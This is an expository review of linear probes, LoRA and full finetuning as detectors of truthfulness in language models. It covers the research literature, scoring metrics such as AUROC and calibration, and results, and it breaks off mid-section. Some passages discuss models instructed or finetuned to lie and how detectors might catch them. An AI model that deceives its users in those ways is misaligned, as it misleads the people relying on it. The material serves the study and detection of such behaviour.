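# Linear probes and finetuned models as detectors of truthfulness in language models

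## Probes, finetuning and what counts as detecting truth

A truthfulness detector for a language model is a classifier that scores how likely a statement, or an answer the model has written, is to be true. Such detectors matter because language models produce hallucinations, fluent output that is false or unsupported, and readers can seldom spot the error from the wording alone. Two kinds of detector use the model itself rather than an outside source of facts. A linear probe classifies the text using the numbers the model computes while processing it, and leaves the model unchanged. A finetuned model is trained further to classify the text itself, usually by producing a verdict such as "correct" or "wrong". A probe has a few thousand trained numbers, while finetuning can change all of a model's billions, so the practical question is how much the extra training improves accuracy.

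### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a result from the current vector and adds it back. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe this process as a stream in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Within a layer, units called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

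An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 800 activations in that model, and a probe normally uses one of them.

Building a probe starts with labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with matching and mismatched names, which gave them true statements and false ones of the same form. The model reads each statement once. The researcher saves one activation, h, together with a label y, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. From then on the probe works only with the saved vectors, which the literature calls frozen features because nobody trains the model's weights for the detection task. The probe computes

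p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid converts the total, including b, to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

Logistic regression trains the probe by finding the w and b that minimize the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over all the statements. A true statement that scores 0.88 adds 0.13 to the loss and one that scores 0.12 adds 2.12, so confident mistakes add the most. The trained probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classes the statements on one side as true.

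The researcher still has to choose which layer and token to probe. Early layers mostly carry surface features of the text, and the last layers serve to predict the next token, so probes often work best on the layers in between. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports 83% accuracy from layer 16 of the 32-layer model Llama-2-7B and 71% from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) selects the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing, on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

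Many studies probe the last token, since by then the model has read everything. Marks and Tegmark used an experiment called patching to find which tokens carry the information about truth. They ran a model on a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in a single activation from a second run in which "Toronto" made the statement true, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation had a strong effect. The punctuation mark was the safer place to probe, because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

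Searching over positions can slightly inflate the reported accuracy. Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every attention head of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the best head scored 83.3%. They used the same validation data to choose that head and to score it, so the figure is probably a little high.

The simplest alternative to logistic regression needs no optimisation at all. A difference-of-means probe averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

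w = μ(true) − μ(false).

If activations have two entries and average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the difference w is (2, 0), and the probe ignores the second entry. Marks and Tegmark argue that this direction can be a better estimate of how a model represents truth than the one logistic regression finds. Logistic regression is fitted only to separate the training examples, so it tilts its boundary away from the truth direction whenever another feature of the statements overlaps with that direction.

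Whether a difference-of-means or logistic regression probe classifies better depends on the test. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained both on Llama-2-7B-chat with a collection of 41 datasets. On kinds of task absent from the training data, difference of means scored 70.5% and logistic regression 69.2%. When the training data included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression scored 79.1% and difference of means 71.6%. Fitting the boundary closely helps mainly when the test data resembles the training data.

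### The first truth probes

The line of work began with a method that used no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote each yes-no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and saved an activation for each version. They then subtracted the average of each group, so that the probe could not succeed by merely spotting the word "Yes". Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a w and b that make two penalties small:

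- [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1;
- min{p(yes), p(no)}², which is zero when one of the two answers gets a probability of 0.

Without the second penalty, a probe that assigned 0.5 to every input would be a perfect solution. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The method finds an axis but cannot determine which end means "true", so the researchers used whichever reading scored higher in the evaluation. When the prompt included several wrongly answered questions before the test question, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model's activations stayed above 82%.

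In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on language model activations, using 6,084 statements labelled true or false. The statements covered six topics. They trained on five and tested on the sixth, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by memorising subject matter. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples and asking it to classify a statement did little better than guessing. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, although it is often grouped with linear probes. At an activation width of 4,096, it has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

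In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked whether a linear direction was enough to separate true statements from false ones, and whether it tracked truth or something correlated with it. Critics had already shown that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not". In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so plausibility alone could not explain the result.

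They also tested how adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements changed the model's output. For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction moved the output 85% of the way to that for a true statement, while the logistic-regression direction moved it 33%. The two probes classified statements about equally well, so a direction that is good for classification need not be one the model relies on.

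For some time it was unclear why a model trained only to predict text would separate true from false statements in this way. Azaria and Mitchell had suggested that the separation helps with prediction, because true and false sentences tend to be followed by different text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model. They trained it on data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and much later developed a linear separation, which improved its predictions. This shows one way the separation could arise, and experiments on pretrained models gave some support for it.

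### Full finetuning and LoRA

Full finetuning continues training all of a model's weights on labelled examples. To detect truth, Liu and colleagues turned each item into a question about whether an answer is correct, and trained all of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights to produce the right verdict. At test time they restricted the model's output to "correct" or "wrong".

A linear probe can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract from the frozen activations. Finetuning changes the layers that compute those activations, so it can make more information extractable in this way. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they applied the logistic-regression probe fitted to the original model, without refitting, to the finetuned model's activations. The probe's accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2%, close to the finetuned model's own 77.7%. Much of the gain from finetuning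 therefore appears along the direction that the probe already used.

Changing every weight is expensive, and each finetuned copy is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper substitute. Suppose a layer contains a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input x gives

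Wx + BAx,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small, often 8 or so. B starts at zero, which means that the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. The trained numbers come to r(d + k) instead of d × k. For a square matrix of width 8,192 at rank 8, that is 131,072 instead of 67 million.

The total number of trained parameters depends on which matrices receive an addition. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, whereas Mallen and colleagues, who used LoRA to build their test models, also adapted the feedforward matrices. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rank-8 additions to every attention and feedforward matrix add 1,294,336 trained parameters per layer, or about 104 million over 80 layers.

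| What is trained in the 70-billion-weight model | Trained numbers | Share of the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one activation | 8,193 (8,192 weights and a bias) | about 0.00001% |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices in attention | about 16 million | 0.02% |
| LoRA, rank 8, all attention and feedforward matrices | about 104 million | 0.15% |
| Full finetuning | about 70 billion | 100% |

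LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full finetuning, but the larger version in the table still trains more than 12,000 times as many as the probe. Like full finetuning, it also acts inside every layer. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA matched full finetuning on general language benchmarks, but we would need separate evidence to know whether it can replace full finetuning for judging answers.

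### Four targets under one name

Studies of "truthfulness" aim at four different properties, and a detector that is good at one may be poor at another.

- **The statement is true.** The label comes from the world, and the statement can come from anyone.
- **The model's own answer is correct.** The label comes from an answer key, and it concerns only text that the model produced.
- **The model believes the statement.** The label has to come from the model's behaviour, for instance from whether it gives the same answer when the question comes in different forms.
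- **The model is lying.** It asserts something that it believes to be false, in order to mislead.

These can differ. For example, suppose a user asks a model which country Tiztoutine is in. The town, which appears in Azaria and Mitchell's paper, is in Morocco.

| Situation | Reply | Statement true | Answer correct | Model believes it | Model is lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has picked up the wrong country in training | "It is in Niger" | no | no | yes | no |
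| The model has the right country but stumbles while writing | "It is in the Republic of Niger" | no | no | no | no |
| The model has the right country and instructions to mislead the user | "It is in Niger" | no | no | no | yes |
| The model has the wrong country and instructions to mislead the user | "It is in Morocco" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The model has the right country but answers vaguely | "It is in Africa" | yes | no | yes | no |

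A model can stumble into an error because it writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. Azaria and Mitchell point out that once the text reads "the republic of", "Morocco" no longer fits, because Morocco is not a republic, so the model names a country that does fit. An activation after the end of that sentence might well reveal the mistake. If the model has instead learned the wrong country, its activations may contain nothing that contradicts the reply, except perhaps some sign of uncertainty. A lie detector should ignore both errors and flag the misleading reply that happens to be true.

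Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of factual statements, not correct question answering, deception or compliance. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the model has complied with the request, but the sentence is false. Marks and Tegmark also used simple facts that their models very likely had right. This keeps the experiments clean, but "true", "believed by the model" and "widely believed" nearly always coincide on such data, so a probe trained on it could be tracking any of them.

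Belief is the hardest of the four to define. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a model as believing something when its answers to related questions agree, and reports that larger models pass this consistency check more often. Whether language models have beliefs remains disputed, but this working definition lets researchers compare what a model asserts under pressure with what it answers otherwise, and so distinguish lies from ignorance. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) gives a case where assertion and belief clearly differ. Someone prompts or finetunes a model to promote a conspiracy theory, although the web text it learned from contains many facts against the theory.

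Mixing up targets also distorts comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, Li and colleagues report a 40-point difference between how accurately a probe sorted true answers from false ones and how often the same LLaMA model wrote a true answer itself. They take this as a sign that the model holds information that it does not express. But part of the difference comes from the tasks, because guessing is right about half the time when sorting answers into two classes and has no comparable success rate when writing a true answer from scratch.

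### How to score a detector

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on the score threshold chosen to separate "true" from "false". AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example, meaning one it is meant to catch, above a random negative one. If three false answers get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true answers get 0.6 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

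AUROC and accuracy can diverge sharply. On sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, Azaria and Mitchell's last-layer classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62%. It ranked the sentences reasonably well, but its threshold of 0.5 was too low, so it called far too many of them true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.87, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

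Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of lies a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag a chosen share of honest answers. It is useful when false alarms do serious harm. With 1,000 honest answers and 100 lies, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold where 10 honest answers trigger an alarm. If 60 of the lies score above it, recall is 60%. A detector can have a high AUROC but low recall at this threshold if a small share of honest answers receive the highest scores. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when lies are rarer. If the same 100 lies were among 100,000 answers, the same threshold would catch 60 lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

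Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a detector gives ten answers a 90% chance of being correct and seven are, its error on that group is 20 percentage points. If it gives ten others a 60% chance and six are correct, its error on that group is zero, and the average error is 10 points. A well-calibrated detector can still fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On a test where half the answers are correct, a detector that assigns 50% to every answer has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

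The last measure puts a probe's score in proportion to that of a stronger detector:

gap recovered = (probe score − floor) / (reference score − floor).

The floor is the score a simple method reaches without the signal under study, and the reference is usually the score of a finetuned model. The formula comes from one that Collin Burns and others introduced in 2023 for a different problem. In their version, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes, the floor is the score of a small model, the reference is the score of a large model trained on correct labels, and the score being evaluated is that of a large model trained on the small model's imperfect labels. Mallen and colleagues adapted the measure to probes, but they used probes for both the floor and the reference, so their percentages do not measure how close probes come to finetuned models.

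The fraction of the gap recovered becomes meaningless when the floor and reference are close. On Mallen and colleagues' capital cities dataset, the floor AUROC was 0.89 and the reference was 0.93, and the fraction for logistic regression was −93%.

How much of finetuning's advantage a probe recovers depends on the baseline. On unseen tasks, Liu and colleagues' logistic-regression probe scored 69.2% and their fully finetuned model scored 77.7%. Compared with guessing, at 50%, the probe recovers 19.2 of 27.7 points, or 69% of the gap. The same Llama model scored 64.8% without further training when the researchers showed it a few examples and asked whether an answer was correct. Compared with that score, the probe recovers only 4.4 of 12.9 points, or 34%.

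## Models finetuned in full to judge answers

Researchers finetuned language models to judge answers before the first truth probes appeared. Two early detectors, a 2021 judge for the TruthfulQA benchmark and a 2022 predictor called P(IK), influenced much of the later work. Their scores are mostly of historical interest because the models behind them are several generations old. The choice of labels and the tests on new data still matter, since later detectors have the same problems.

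### The TruthfulQA judge

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) finetuned a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights, called GPT-judge, to grade free-text answers in *TruthfulQA*. The benchmark has 817 questions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", so without GPT-judge a person would have to read another 817 answers for each new model. Given a question and an answer, GPT-judge scores the answer by the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next token.

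The training set had about 22,400 labelled answers. The researchers wrote about 6,900 of them as true and false reference answers. Language models produced the other 15,500 or so, and people labelled those by hand. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score.

Lin and colleagues trained the judge through OpenAI's finetuning service and do not specify which weights the service updated. They describe the judge as "finetuned end-to-end", which suggests full finetuning.

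The judge was tested on new models by leaving one family of models out of its training data at a time and comparing its verdicts on that family with human ones. The agreement is summarised as 90–96%, but the results for individual models vary more widely. The table compares some of these results with those of two simpler methods: giving every answer the same verdict, and checking whether an answer is more like the true or the false reference answers.

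| Who wrote the answers | GPT-judge | Same verdict for every answer | Best comparison with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 96.2% | 79.6% | 90.9% |
| The same model, prompted for long answers | 79.8% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion weights | 91.1% | 53.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 83.1% | 56.4% | 62.2% |
| A human participant | 89.5% | 94% | 81.0% |

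Because 94% of the human participant's answers were true, calling all of them true would have agreed with the human labels more often than the judge did. The judge was trained on answers from models that were wrong far more often, and it rejected some careful human answers. It also had trouble with long or qualified replies. For example, it marked as false an answer that joked about the Loch Ness Monster before correctly naming the Atlantic salmon as the largest animal in the lake. This is a serious weakness for grading current chat models, which tend to write long, qualified answers.

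The judge's training data also included every question, along with true and false answers to it. The agreement figures therefore measure how well it graded new answers to familiar questions, not how well it would grade answers about unfamiliar facts. Lin and colleagues intended it only for their own benchmark, where it ranked the models within each family in the same order as the human graders did.

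OpenAI had withdrawn Curie, the model underlying the original judge, by February 2024. Ai2, a research institute, built a replacement, *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, on Meta's open Llama-2-7B. Ai2 offers it only for grading answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark and warns that it may fail on new prompts.

### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights to estimate, before writing anything, whether they would answer a question correctly. This estimate is called P(IK), short for the probability that "I know".

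The labels came from the models' own performance on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled 1 and 10 labeled 0. Training used the logistic regression loss, which is smallest on average when the prediction equals the share of correct answers, or 0.67 for this question.

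Kadavath and colleagues added a "value head", an extra output that produces the score at the question's last token, and finetuned the entire model along with it. They did not also train the head alone on a frozen model, so their results do not show how much finetuning the rest of the model contributed.

One version was trained on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version's training data included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives each version's AUROC and its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

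| Test task | Trained on trivia: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

A model finetuned on trivia ranked arithmetic answers well, but the probabilities it gave them were inaccurate. On story completion, it gave low scores to nearly every answer, and its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. Training on more varied data helped even on GSM8K, although the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there. Larger models also transferred better to new tasks than smaller ones.

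A high P(IK) could mean that the model has the answer or that the question is easy. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues finetuned two 12-billion-parameter models that had been pretrained on different text, then looked at questions that only one of them got right. The model that was right gave these questions an average P(IK) of 46–48%, and the other gave them 41%. They also trained each model to predict which questions the other would answer correctly. For one model's answers, both models predicted equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For the other's, the model predicting its own answers scored 0.872 and the other model scored 0.846. Much of P(IK) therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is in general, with a smaller part specific to the model.

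The score responded to new information. The 52-billion-parameter model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question, the score rose to 78%, although finetuning had included no such articles.

The same paper introduced P(True), a form of self-classification that needs no training. The model writes an answer, then reads the question and that answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)". Unlike P(IK), which is the same for every answer to a question, P(True) can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

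Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) separated correct from incorrect answers noticeably in the largest model, but the probabilities were badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model several of its other attempts also helped, though it helped more with short answers than with code or mathematics. Models judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model is more likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

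### Versions of P(IK) fitted to frozen features

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept the idea of P(IK) but did not finetune the model. They fitted logistic regression to its final activation to predict whether its answer was correct. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.687, about the same as P(True) at 0.698. It did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. P(IK) scored 0.864 on trivia, but with different models and questions, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the effect of freezing the weights.

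Their own method, semantic entropy, did better, with an average of 0.790. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Group answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Compute H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven name one city, two name another and one names a third, H is 0.80. High entropy suggests that the model is making something up. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the entropy is low. This might happen with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

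Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a single activation. They computed semantic entropy for each training question, split the values into high and low, and fitted logistic regression to those labels, which requires no answer key. The probe can read the last token of the answer or, like P(IK), the last token of the question, before the model has replied. It worked slightly less well when it read only the question.

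The paper compares the entropy probe with a probe of the same form trained on correctness. On the datasets used for training, the two were about equally good at spotting wrong answers. The average AUROC difference ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe, depending on the model and answer length. On unseen datasets, the entropy probe was ahead in all six comparisons, by 0.022 to 0.105. The severity of this test is unclear because the paper describes it once as training on all datasets but one and once as training on only one.

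Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. A correctness probe may also learn shortcuts that fail on new data, such as which subjects the model is good at. Their own probe could use shortcuts too: on a biomedical dataset, it would have predicted entropy well just by recognising yes-no questions, which allow few different answers. Another experiment gives better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and the probe's estimates of high entropy fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

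The probe performed worse than full semantic entropy, which takes about ten times as much compute to run. The main comparisons include no finetuned detector, so they do not measure the gap between probing and finetuning. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later built the probe into a hallucination detector for models that answer from retrieved documents.

### Whether LoRA can replace full finetuning

P(IK) required training all 52 billion of the model's weights, whereas most later detectors use LoRA. If LoRA learns less than full finetuning, a probe will look better against a LoRA detector than it would against a fully finetuned one. The best evidence on whether LoRA learns less comes from tasks other than judging answers.

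In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using both LoRA and full finetuning. They trained on either billions of tokens of raw text or several passes through much smaller sets of questions and answers. The table shows the highest share of test problems solved with each method, with LoRA at the high rank of 256.

| Training data | Full finetuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
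|---|---|---|
| Raw code, up to 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Raw mathematical text, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA fell behind full finetuning when trained on billions of tokens, and the gap grew with more data. It kept up on the smaller datasets, but for code it did so only at high rank. After four passes through the code data, rank 64 reached 41.7% and rank 16 reached 35.8%. Many studies use low ranks like 16.

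*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, is more favourable to LoRA. It covers Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, LoRA with enough rank learned as fast as full finetuning and reached about the same loss. Lower ranks fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. LoRA also did worse than full finetuning when training batches were large, even with only 10,000 examples, and a higher rank did not help. The study measured prediction loss in these tests, whereas Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems, which may explain part of the difference.

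A truth detector trained only on true-or-false labels should rarely lack the capacity to store them. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so the 22,400 labels used to train GPT-judge carry at most 22,400 bits. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, even rank-1 additions to every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which have about 3 million parameters, could store about 6 million bits.

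LoRA's settings are more likely to cause problems. Thinking Machines found that applying LoRA only to the attention matrices, as in the original LoRA paper, did worse than applying it to the feedforward matrices, even when both trained the same number of parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA, which sets the size of each training step, was about ten times that for full finetuning. A study that gets either setting wrong will underestimate what finetuning can add to a probe.

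LoRA may do better on unfamiliar topics, because it tends to keep more of what the model already knew. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, a model fully finetuned on 20 billion tokens of code averaged 54.5% on tests of common sense and school science, while one trained with LoRA at rank 256 averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematical text, the two methods scored almost the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, although a high learning rate can reverse this. Forgetting could plausibly harm a judge of truth, which relies on facts from the original training. In image models, full finetuning can do worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

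None of these LoRA experiments tested truth detection. Liu and colleagues compared a probe with full finetuning, and Kapoor and others later compared a probe with LoRA on exam questions. If the performance gap between the probe and the finetuned model differs across the two studies, the difference could come from the finetuning method, the models or the questions. Separating these causes would require running a probe, LoRA and full finetuning on the same answers.

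## Predicting whether an exam answer is correct

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained a probe and two LoRA detectors on the same graded answers, but did not try full finetuning. On exam questions with answer options, the probe did better than methods that need no training. On questions without options, it did worse than LoRA. They concluded that frozen features are typically insufficient for confidence estimates that generalise well. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the probe used only one layer and its input did not include the yes-no question that the best LoRA detector answered.

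### Three detectors trained on the same answers

Each detector estimates the chance that a model's own answer is correct. Kapoor and colleagues used LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, Mistral with 7 billion, and the chat version of each, which makes six models. The training data came from 16 public datasets, including science questions, reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. Each model answered the questions, and the researchers kept about 20,000 graded answers. They trained three detectors:

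- **The frozen probe.** A small neural network takes the last-layer activation after the model has read the question and the answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.
- **LoRA with a classifier head.** The same network sits on top of the model, but rank-8 LoRA matrices train along with it, so the activations can change too.
- **LoRA with a question.** The text continues after the answer with a question about whether it is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. LoRA trains the model to choose the right option, and the probability of "ii" serves as the confidence.

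The test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects from abstract algebra to world religions. None of the training data came from it. In the multiple-choice form, the model replied with the letter of an option. Kapoor and colleagues also made an open-ended form by removing the options, so the model had to write the answer itself.

Written answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice letters because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare each written answer with the key. To check this grader, they estimated a LLaMA-2 model's accuracy in five subjects twice, once with GPT-3.5 and once by hand. The two estimates differed by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in anatomy and elementary mathematics. With GPT-4 as the grader, the average difference would have been 4.5 points. Mistakes in opposite directions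 cancel out in an accuracy estimate, so the share of wrong labels may be higher than these figures suggest. Wrong labels tend to lower the measured AUROC of every detector on open-ended questions.

Two further steps mainly affected calibration. During LoRA training, the researchers penalised changes to the model's next-token predictions for the answer. If p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and q is the finetuned model's, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

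JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so the penalty is zero when p and q are the same. The penalty cut average calibration error across the six models from 29.9% to 10.8%, but raised average AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

After training, the researchers used 2,000 held-out answers for temperature scaling, which divides the total that enters the sigmoid by a number T. With T = 2, a total of 2 gives a confidence of 0.73 instead of 0.88. The order of the answers stays the same, so this step can improve calibration but not AUROC.

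### Results on multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Kapoor and colleagues compared the detectors with several methods that need labelled answers only for temperature scaling. They used self-classification, asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and sampled ten answers to measure how far they agreed with the original one. For multiple-choice questions, they also used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter.

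The frozen probe beat these methods on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, a good score required both LoRA and the added question. The paper shows the MMLU scores only in a plot, so the exact size of the gap is not available. Sampling produced well-calibrated confidence but did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated percentages ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained detectors did, but they were poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

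Part of the difference between the two formats comes from how a model expresses uncertainty. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The probability of that letter is a fair measure of the model's confidence, and a better one in more accurate models. For a written answer, the probability is divided among all the wordings of the same idea. Kapoor and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure that adjusts for length, generally did not predict whether a written answer was correct, and did not become a better predictor in more accurate models.

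LoRA needed surprisingly few labels. The researchers trained detectors for the three chat models on 200 to about 20,000 answers to open-ended questions. With 1,000 answers, the detector beat self-classification and sampling and gained most of the benefit of the full set. Gains were small after about 5,000. A thousand labels cannot teach a model much about 57 subjects, so the training probably helps it use knowledge already in the model. The scores across subjects fit this explanation, since the detector did about as well in social science as in other fields despite having almost no social science in its training data.

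The probe and LoRA also differed clearly when the question format changed. A probe trained on multiple-choice answers did not transfer well to open-ended ones, but LoRA with a question did, and even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended answers. Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice answers was easier.

The added question may explain much of this. A probe trained on multiple choice learns from activations at a single letter, then must classify activations at the end of a phrase. With the question added, the text ends in the same words in both formats. Kapoor and colleagues did not test transfer for LoRA with a classifier head, so we can't tell whether the question or the LoRA training made the difference.

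They also tested LoRA with a question, but not the probe, on 62 easy programming problems. The training data contained no code. The table gives AUROC and calibration error.

| Model that wrote the code | Problems solved | Self-classification | LoRA with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 of 62 | 0.569 / 41.0% | 0.800 / 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 0.662 / 70.2% | 0.851 / 21.4% |
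| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 0.471 / 52.7% | 0.702 / 56.1% |

LoRA improved the ranking in all three cases, but its confidence was badly calibrated in two of them. The LLaMA-2 result depends on how the detector scored two correct programs, so it is very uncertain. On a separate set of questions without a known answer, the LoRA detector was appropriately less confident than self-classification.

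A small study with 181 people tested whether such confidence scores are useful. Participants answered 60 MMLU questions, most with suggestions from Mistral 7B Instruct, and about 20 people saw each version of the display. People relied more on the model when the LoRA detector gave a high score, and largely ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy.

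### Question difficulty as a shortcut

A detector can predict errors without checking any answers, for example by learning which subjects a model is bad at. Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of a detector's performance this shortcut could explain.

The researchers replaced the model's answers in the training data for LoRA with a question with incorrect options, but kept the original labels. For example, if a model had correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, the training example might pair the question with "Sydney" and still carry the label "correct". Because the new answer is unrelated to the label, the detector can only learn which questions the model tends to get right.

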